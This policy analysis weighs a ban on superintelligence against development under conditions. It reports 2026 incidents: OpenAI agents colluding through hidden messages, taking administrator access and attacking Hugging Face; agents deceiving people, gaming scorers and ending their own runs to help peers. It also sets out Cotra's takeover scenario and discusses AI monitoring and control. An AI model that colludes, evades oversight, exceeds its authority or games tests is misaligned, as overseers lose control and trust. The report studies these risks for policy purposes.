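Surveys of AI researchers provide the best-known estimates of extinction risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

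The answers changed with the wording. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only one possible cause. The questions went to different people, but random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

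That effect is large enough to decide whether a ban is justified. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a needless ban, the threshold calculated earlier is 9.1 per cent, so a government would ban superintelligence based on the answers to one wording and permit it based on the answers to the other. If the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad, both sets of answers support a ban.

Wording affected the dates even more. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

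Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more on the general extinction question, so only about 7 or 8 per cent of everyone contacted are known to hold that view. Those who didn't respond may have similar opinions, but worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also three years old, and publishing papers on machine learning does not make someone good at predicting unprecedented events. Still, the survey shows that many people in the field take extinction seriously, contrary to the claim that only outsiders do.

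Some of the people building the most advanced systems give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger knows the systems well, and he is probably sincere, because his statement is awkward for his employer. But people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and his figure is a personal judgement like the others.

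### Whether today's safeguards would hold

The events before the Hugging Face attack reflect poorly on OpenAI's safeguards. Agents in its research systems had begun behaving this way in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system, which they were also using to leave messages for one another. An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to investigate. It dealt with the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. OpenAI allowed testing to restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

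The attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. During part of that time, agents were also compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. Once alerted, AISI responded faster and contained its incident within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network security because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

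The models did all of this with weaker safeguards than a released product has, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. METR also thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not investigate this. But developers have to remove some protections to find out what a model can do, and they do this with their newest and least understood systems. Safeguards that apply only to customers do not cover this testing in developers' own laboratories.

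There is some evidence that training can correct the behaviour. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. The improvement is impressive, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Such a test could also miss rare failures. For example, a model that made no attempts in 100 trials could still have a true rate of up to 3 per cent, and at that rate a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once would see hundreds of attempts. OpenAI has since shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

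Companies also monitor their agents. Anthropic says that about 30,000 were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These figures show that Anthropic monitors its agents on a large scale, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed, which is the number that matters most. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

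### From rogue agents to extinction

The incidents were serious, but agents that cheat on a test are far from a superintelligence that kills everyone. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, describes how one might lead to the other in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in her own name. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems that might detect it. They then draw in newer, more capable models. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the hidden agents gain control of its operations and of the next generation of AI. Governments and armies may depend on these systems by then, which would allow the agents to seize power by force.

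Cotra thinks that leading agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but she calls the later steps only plausible. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months before, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This is an impression, not a measurement. The overall probability depends heavily on the later steps. If her account has five steps, the chance of a takeover is 59 per cent when each step has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, and 3 per cent when each has a 50 per cent chance. Even if a takeover happened, it might leave most people alive.

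People who take the incidents as confirmation stress that the predicted behaviour appeared without anyone asking for it. It appeared in models from different companies, and at OpenAI it returned within a day or so of a repair. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further cases across all the major AI companies. Cotra adds that the agents were not trying hard to hide from people but easily could have, so the next group may give no clear warning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. He uses the term more broadly than this report does, since OpenAI regained control of its systems, but the agents controlled parts of them for days.

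A competing interpretation is that developers gave impossible tasks to poorly contained systems, and that the results were predictable. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Another suggested that "rogue" was the wrong word for systems that were trying very hard to finish their assignment. The agents had no evident aim beyond passing, and people stopped them after noticing what they were doing. On this view, the remedy is better isolation, solvable tasks and more careful training, all of which AISI and OpenAI have begun to introduce.

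METR also found that some agents deliberately ended their own runs because doing so would give the others useful information about the scorer, which complicates both readings. This counts against today's agents having a general drive to survive, but it fits the underlying theory, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal. These agents were willing to stop for a goal they shared, and a group that can replace its members is harder to stop than a single agent.

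The less likely the incidents would be if superintelligence were controllable, the more they should raise an estimate of the risk of extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they had a 90 per cent chance of happening if future systems will escape control and a 45 per cent chance if developers will learn to correct those systems. An estimate of 5 per cent would then rise to just under 10 per cent. If poor containment made the incidents equally likely in both cases, the estimate should not change. Immature agents with weak safeguards would probably misbehave either way, so the increase should be modest. The incidents do little to settle whether superintelligence is impossible to control even in principle, as some theorists argue.

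Tracking the behaviour as models become more capable would provide better evidence. The case for controlled development would be stronger if careful training removed the behaviour and it stayed away in stronger models under realistic conditions, while the case for a ban would be stronger if it kept returning in forms that are harder to detect. Astra's clean result and the shelving of its successor support opposite conclusions. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers trace the worst ones to their causes in training, which would help to show whether the behaviour is going away or becoming harder to detect.

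| Finding | What it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes, and a laboratory can fail to notice for days | That agents would resist shutdown or seek power for its own sake |
| 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs | Agents sometimes deceive real people without instructions to do so | How often this happens in ordinary use |
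| OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking | AI can cause serious damage to computer systems | That attackers will gain more than defenders |
| 5.2 per cent of novices with AI completed the biology tasks, and 6.6 per cent without it | Mid-2025 models gave beginners no large advantage | That newer models, or trained users, pose no danger |
| AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February | AI is taking over more of the work of building AI | That progress has doubled in speed or will run away |
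| METR's time horizon reached at least 16 hours | Models can complete much longer software tasks than in 2023 | How long a task the newest models can handle |
| Forecasts range from the late 2020s to 2050 and beyond | Very capable AI could arrive before a treaty is ready | When superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will be dangerous |
| Median AI researcher put extinction or a similar disaster at 5 or 10 per cent | Concern is common within the field | A reliable probability |
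| Astra made no attempt to cheat in OpenAI's simulation | Training can reduce known kinds of misbehaviour | That it removes rare, hidden or new kinds |

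## The case for prohibition now

Nobody can yet say whether developers could control a superintelligent system. Supporters of a prohibition think governments should act anyway, because by the time anyone has proof of the danger, it may be too late to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

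### The argument step by step

The argument starts from what companies are trying to build. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Alibaba have publicly said they aim to build superintelligence, as Leahy and Alfour note in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* Leahy and Alfour work with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. Few critics dispute that this is the companies' aim, though many doubt that they are close to achieving it.

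Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Engineers don't write that behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the model's goals from the numbers. Many different goals could produce the behaviour that training rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced a species that invented contraception. They expect a superintelligence to pursue something its developers never intended, and to kill people either as a side effect or to stop them from building a rival.

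The comparison with evolution is limited because developers can inspect and correct their models to some extent, and because models learn a great deal about human values from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. That is true, but the example of evolution shows only that training can produce unintended goals, not that it nearly always will or that the goals would be lethal.

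Failure would also be irreversible. Engineers learned to build safe bridges and rockets partly by studying the ones that collapsed or exploded. People who lost control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt, so the methods researchers developed on weaker systems would have to work on the first system strong enough to defeat them.

Developers also would not know when they had reached their last safe chance to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team. They write that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities, and that once AI can do AI research, it might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years.

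A good safety record might be evidence that AI is safer overall, even though the next generation is more dangerous than the first was. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will escape control, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that earlier generations give no warning. The first generation then carries a 5 per cent risk. After five safe generations, the chance that any of the remaining five will escape control has fallen to 33 per cent, but the risk from the next one has risen to 6.7 per cent.

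Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI development must halt before the danger is proven. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, because specialised chips spread to more places and developers learn to do more with fewer of them. If weaker systems do give warning, however, developers could continue until they see it. Supporters of controlled development can treat the incidents of 2026 as warnings of this kind. Those on MIRI's side reply that a warning helps only if somebody knows how to remove the cause, not just the symptom.

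The case for a ban does not require the certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares's title suggests. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. By the earlier formula, that risk justifies a fully effective ban if the catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as a needless ban. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But nuclear engineers can calculate many of those risks from a reactor's design, while the 10 per cent figure comes from opinion.

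### Why incidents matter less to Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares' argument for a ban relies on a theory about goals and on human ignorance of what happens inside the models, with cases of misbehaviour as illustrations. Critics often respond by explaining the incidents away, for example by pointing out that OpenAI had set its agents impossible tasks. This does little to weaken the argument. If every agent had behaved well in 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares could still have said that a system able to recognise a test will pass it whatever its goals are.

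MIRI's position is less uniform than that, because Scher and colleagues do cite misbehaviour as evidence. They mention models that cheat on tasks and lie to users, and how easily people get around models' safety rules. Anyone who counts such behaviour as evidence of danger must also count its absence as evidence of safety, a point Yudkowsky himself made in a 2007 essay on probability.

In the earlier invented figures, the incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening if future systems will escape control and a 45 per cent chance otherwise. Someone who began by putting the chance of escape at 50 per cent would raise it to 67 per cent after the incidents, but would have lowered it to 15 per cent after a year without any. So a person who thinks a clean record would mean almost nothing must also think the incidents mean little. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this more easily than most campaigners,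 since their case does not need the incidents.

Politicians have relied on recent AI incidents much more than Yudkowsky and Soares have. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, they said people had learned in recent months that models can get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate AI research, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A few years without such incidents could weaken support for the bill without answering Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

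### What the main texts would prohibit

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed within months, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The demand is a single sentence that specifies no technical limits or enforcement plan, which probably helped such different people agree on it.

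The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. This is good evidence that Americans are uneasy, but weaker evidence of support for a treaty. The 64 per cent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who want a conditional one, and respondents did not have to weigh medical benefits or Chinese competition against the danger.

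MIRI's draft treaty has the details that the Statement lacks. It measures training by the total number of calculations, or "operations", that computers perform to produce a model:

- Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would need neither.
- Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

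The limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much computation.

The limit on chips makes secret training slow. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a group with 16 of them could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Yudkowsky and Soares' book suggests a lower limit of eight advanced chips.

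Under the draft treaty, a council led by the United States and China would oversee the agreement. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to them. States would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and they would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, and they list the drawbacks of this ban, including lost benefits, leaks of sensitive information and the end of the American lead.

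The British bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented the bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had written it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

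ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with sentences of up to life in prison. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research without human approval at each important stage. The bill also rejects controlled development on the companies' own terms, since a developer accused of intentional development could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

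The American bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also temporarily pause development of models that take at least 10^25 operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Developers could not modify these models during the pause, which might prevent them from correcting faults. Afterward, they would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, so the bill leads to controlled development for everything short of superintelligence.

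| Text | What it would stop | For how long | Reasons its supporters give | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Dangers from lost freedom to extinction, with no probabilities | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI team's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Possibly decades | Theory, ignorance of how models work, expert estimates and some misbehaviour | Solutions to the main problems of controlling superintelligence |
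| Sobel's bill, 8 September 2026, as drafted by ControlAI | Development and use of superintelligence, and automated AI research | No end date | Nobody knows how to control such a system | A new Act of Parliament |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026: ban | Development and use of superintelligence | Permanently | Scientists' warnings and recent incidents | A new Act of Congress |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Training and modification of models above 10^25 operations | Until the new department is ready | The same | A fully staffed department with safety rules in force |

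Neither bill is close to becoming law. The British government refused to support Sobel's bill and said it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members rarely pass without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Nevertheless, more than 70 MPs and peers have called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt Sobel's bill, according to ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

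Both versions of the American bill were still in committee in early November, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress, since the Democrats won both chambers in November. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), though he appeared to mean AI in general.

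Some employees of AI companies support the American bill for different reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz would have to change that estimate to drop his support, whereas Cerón Uribe might only need to be persuaded that the odds were good enough.

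### Data centres and narrower tools

Some campaigners would rather stop the construction of new data centres in the United States. ControlAI opposes this. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would use the data centres they already have, improve their algorithms or build abroad. They also call a national ban "unilateral disarmament", because the same computers serve science, business and the armed forces. They prefer agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined.

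They make an exception for superintelligence, which they think a country should ban even if no other country does, since an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. The British draft goes further. It would only monitor computing power, but it would ban automated AI research within three months of becoming law, whether or not any other country did the same. British companies would give up a commercially valuable method that foreign rivals could still use, which is the sort of sacrifice Leahy and Alfour warn the United States against.

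Aguirre would draw the line by type of system and allow the "tool AI" mentioned earlier, such as AlphaFold, which is very capable at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes strict legal liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. It would also cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and limit how fast a system may run, because many fast copies of a human-level system could together do superhuman work.

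His proposal would preserve more of AI's benefits than the MIRI draft, but the agents that companies now sell are already fairly general and autonomous. The higher cap also leaves more room for a dangerous system. Whether the cap is low enough depends on how much training a dangerous system requires, a question Scher and colleagues consider unanswerable at present.

### Objections to a prohibition

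Scientists might never reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe. Nobody could observe a superintelligence before building one, and a few prominent dissenters might be enough to keep the ban in place. The moratorium on human gene editing had a similar condition, which led Alta Charo to call it a disguised ban. Supporters of the Statement can reply that consensus does not mean unanimity, and that if most experts cannot agree a system is safe, nobody should build it. This is a reasonable place to put the burden of proof. But if they would accept a ban that never ends, they should count the benefits as lost, not just delayed.

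Advocates of prohibition could make the condition of expert agreement on safety more precise by naming a panel and the results it would need to see. A survey would be a poor substitute, since a change of wording moved researchers' median estimate of catastrophe from 5 to 10 per cent. The requirement of public support protects people's right to refuse a risk. No experiment could satisfy it, because voters could reject a system that experts considered safe.

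Enforcing a ban might require force. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Scher and colleagues' plan relies first on sanctions and visa bans but also allows states to "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if necessary. Leahy and Alfour refer to a right of self-defence. An attack could start a war, and a war between nuclear powers could itself kill a large part of humanity. Advocates answer that clear warnings would make an attack unlikely, and that states already threaten force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

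That precedent is not very encouraging, because historians still dispute whether Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor delayed Iraq's weapons programme or drove it to work harder in secret. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of force might therefore deter a small state, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China, whose compliance would depend mostly on whether they thought the ban served their own interests.

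A regime strong enough to stop superintelligence could give a few governments dangerous power over everyone else. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would control how the rest of the world uses advanced chips, and officials would monitor some scientific research. The British draft would let the home secretary order a developer to stop work for six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law. The home secretary would have to explain each renewal to Parliament. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some authoritarian risk but think the present race creates more. They have a point, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have more power than any inspectorate. But here they compare the ban only with an uncontrolled race, and licensing by several independent bodies might concentrate power less than either.

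Superintelligence is hard to define. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This arguably described models already on sale. By 23 September the sponsors had changed the definition to AI that exceeds people in "most" fields. The British definition could cover a specialised hacking program that disabled police communications, but might miss a brilliant scientific system that posed no obvious threat to the authorities.

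Advocates reply that laws often restrict something measurable in order to prevent a harm that is harder to measure, as speed limits do to prevent dangerous driving. A limit on training works the same way, and ControlAI's draft adds a list of AI skills to treat as warning signs, such as hacking and manipulation. If a developer substantially improved one of these skills, a court would presume that its work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence. Such rules are easier to enforce than a definition of superintelligence, but they inevitably cover some harmless work. A company that trained a model to find flaws in its customers' software might have to defend itself in court.

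A limit on training also weakens as algorithms improve. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that a model like GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and now costs about $73. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If better algorithms alone caused that fall and it continued, then in five years a training run at MIRI's limit would achieve as much as a run about a hundred times larger does today. The true effect would be smaller, because chips have also become cheaper.

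Leahy and Alfour use Karpathy's estimate to argue against a ban on data centres, but it counts against every fixed limit on training. The American bill would let the head of the new department adjust the bill's threshold each year, and MIRI's draft would also let countries lower its limits. Scher and colleagues would restrict research to slow the improvement. This makes the plan more likely to last but requires countries to police research as well as hardware, and Scher has acknowledged elsewhere that a research ban is much harder to verify.

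### What would change the advocates' minds

Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Their conclusion could therefore change if AI were built differently or understood far better. Engineers would need to specify a system's goals, check that it had them, and give a good reason to expect those goals to survive as the system became more capable. Passing many behaviour tests would not be enough because, under their theory, a dangerous system could pass them too.

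Scher and colleagues would similarly maintain the halt until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That gives research a clear direction, but somebody would still have to decide which results counted as a solution. One possible test is to give models hidden goals and ask independent teams to identify them from the models' internal workings alone. Repeated success, including on models that try to conceal their goals, would weaken the claim that nobody can know a model's goals. Advocates of the halt could still object that a superintelligence might hide its goals better than any model tested.

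Sobel's reasoning also allows for new evidence. He argued in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, but the ban in ControlAI's draft applies whatever the method. Ministers would have to review the rules on warning skills at least every six months in light of the best available science, but would have no such duty for the ban itself.

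## The case for development under conditions

Some people who prefer conditions to a ban still think the risk is serious. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of conditional commitments for AI companies, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 per cent if developers built AI powerful enough for this soon, using methods much like those of the time. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop enhancing general AI at once, and might spend decades pausing or taking small steps between pauses. He backed conditions because many people who reject a pause today might agree that certain discoveries would justify one. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which would do better under conditions than under a pause. That is a reason to check his argument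 carefully, though he also said that company policies were not enough and that governments should impose stricter ones.

### If-then commitments and safety cases

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified protective step if a specified dangerous capability or behaviour appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example in which the "if" condition, or tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store its files so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model. In practice, this means pausing development when tests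 show that the tripwire is close and the safeguards aren't ready.

Nobody can run the ideal test, which would give novices the model and see whether they managed to make and release a weapon. The closest substitutes are laboratory tasks with harmless materials, like the 2025 trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it. The easiest to run are written questions about biology. Answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice, so a model that fails is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Leading models now pass, so written questions can no longer show that they are probably safe. The 2025 trial took eight weeks and was still too small to settle whether AI helps novices. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month or two after GPT-6 Astra, and a company could not keep up that pace if it waited for a trial of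 this kind.

A tripwire covers only a danger that somebody has thought of beforehand. A safety case is broader. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries. The developer breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, is now examining four such claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, as the blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

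- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend on the last, because if monitors could not detect such reasoning, a lack of observed attempts would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

### From a test result to a halt

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a test result can lead to a decision. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. So it applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to better protected systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

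OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a serious security breach seems likely and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

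Finally, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. The Hugging Face break-in had also prompted these steps, so the test result was not the only cause. OpenAI later confirmed the rating and released Astra with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

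### Many small thresholds

A ban needs evidence strong enough to justify giving up all the benefits at once. Under conditions, each measure needs only enough evidence to justify its own cost. The earlier example put the loss from a fatal launch at 100 and the loss from a needless ban at 10. If a measure costs c when it proves needless and prevents a share f of catastrophes, it is worthwhile when the risk is above

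c / (c + 100f).

The next table applies this formula to invented costs. Its last column shows how strong the evidence must be for someone who starts with an estimate of 0.1 per cent.

| Measure | Cost if needless | Catastrophes prevented | Risk threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 0.02 | 10% | 0.2% | 2 to 1 |
| Outside review | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% | 5 to 1 |
| Temporary halt | 1 | 50% | 2% | 20 to 1 |
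| Ban | 10 | 100% | 9.1% | 100 to 1 |

An experiment that raised the estimate from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent would therefore justify monitoring and outside review but not a halt. Each row compares a measure with doing nothing. If monitoring already prevents some catastrophes, the next measure has fewer left to prevent, so justifying it requires somewhat stronger evidence.

The burden of proof can also shift at the tripwire. A developer may continue below it unless tests reveal a danger, but above it the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Karnofsky thinks this arrangement could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon also expect the safeguards to be required soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the arrangement to require little more than tests.

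The drawback is that somebody has to enforce each of these thresholds, often when a valuable system is nearly ready. If a company has a 90 per cent chance of obeying each of ten costly stops, and the decisions are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of obeying all ten. A ban also has to survive years of political pressure, but its defenders don't have to refuse another almost finished system every few months.

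### Shulman on when to pause

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks people who want a pause should save it for later. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he supported the 2023 statement comparing the extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause.

He argues that extra time is most valuable once AI has begun to automate AI research. Progress may then be so fast that developers have two months for safety work that needs two years. For example, if AI does safety research ten times as fast as people, a one-month halt at that stage allows as much research as people would do in ten months, provided people can trust the results. In Bostrom's model, the best pause also comes late, but after the system is ready.

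Shulman expects political support to grow once people have clear evidence of what AI can do. A voluntary pause before then may use up willingness that developers will need later. It could also weaken the companies that care most about safety, because the least worried companies would keep working and gain influence. The 2023 letter covered the training of large models but not chip production or data centres, so countries that ignored it could have caught up in all three. Shulman would rather spend political effort on safety research and on government powers to stop companies cutting corners, which he thinks would achieve more and meet less resistance. He might feel differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

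*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* makes the opposite case. By the time AI can speed up safety research, stopping will mean giving up far more money. It will also speed up work on more capable systems, probably more than it speeds up safety research, because AI tends to be best at tasks with easily measured results. If one person with a leading model can do research that used to take a team of PhDs, secret work will be harder for inspectors to catch.

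These are good reasons not to leave the preparations until the last moment, especially if, as Scher and colleagues argue, developers can't tell when that moment has come. It is also unclear whether an early pause uses up the will for a later one. OpenAI stopped training twice within three months in 2026, although halts of a few days or weeks are little evidence of whether a company could endure a year-long pause. Shulman's argument for waiting is also weaker now. If Anthropic is right that AI led about a quarter of its research in August, the period he wanted to save the pause for may be close.

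### Whether a pause would harm safety research

Some opponents of a pause think it would make AI more dangerous by interrupting the experiments that make it safer. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they test it and correct the faults they find. A pause would confine safety researchers to existing models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose systems worth studying and worked mostly on theory, and these opponents think that work did little to help control later models.

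They also expect hardware to keep improving during a pause. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled roughly every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year halt in training, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power by the end, and AI might advance suddenly when training resumed.

The hardware argument matters much more for long halts than for short ones, since six months at the same rate would add only about 15 per cent. The argument about experiments is weaker than it was in 2020, because researchers could spend a pause studying models that already deceive people and evade controls. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could learn a huge amount from existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", timed just before dangerous AI arrives so that researchers can use the most advanced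 models that are not yet dangerous. This answers the argument about experiments, but people would have to recognise when to start the pause.

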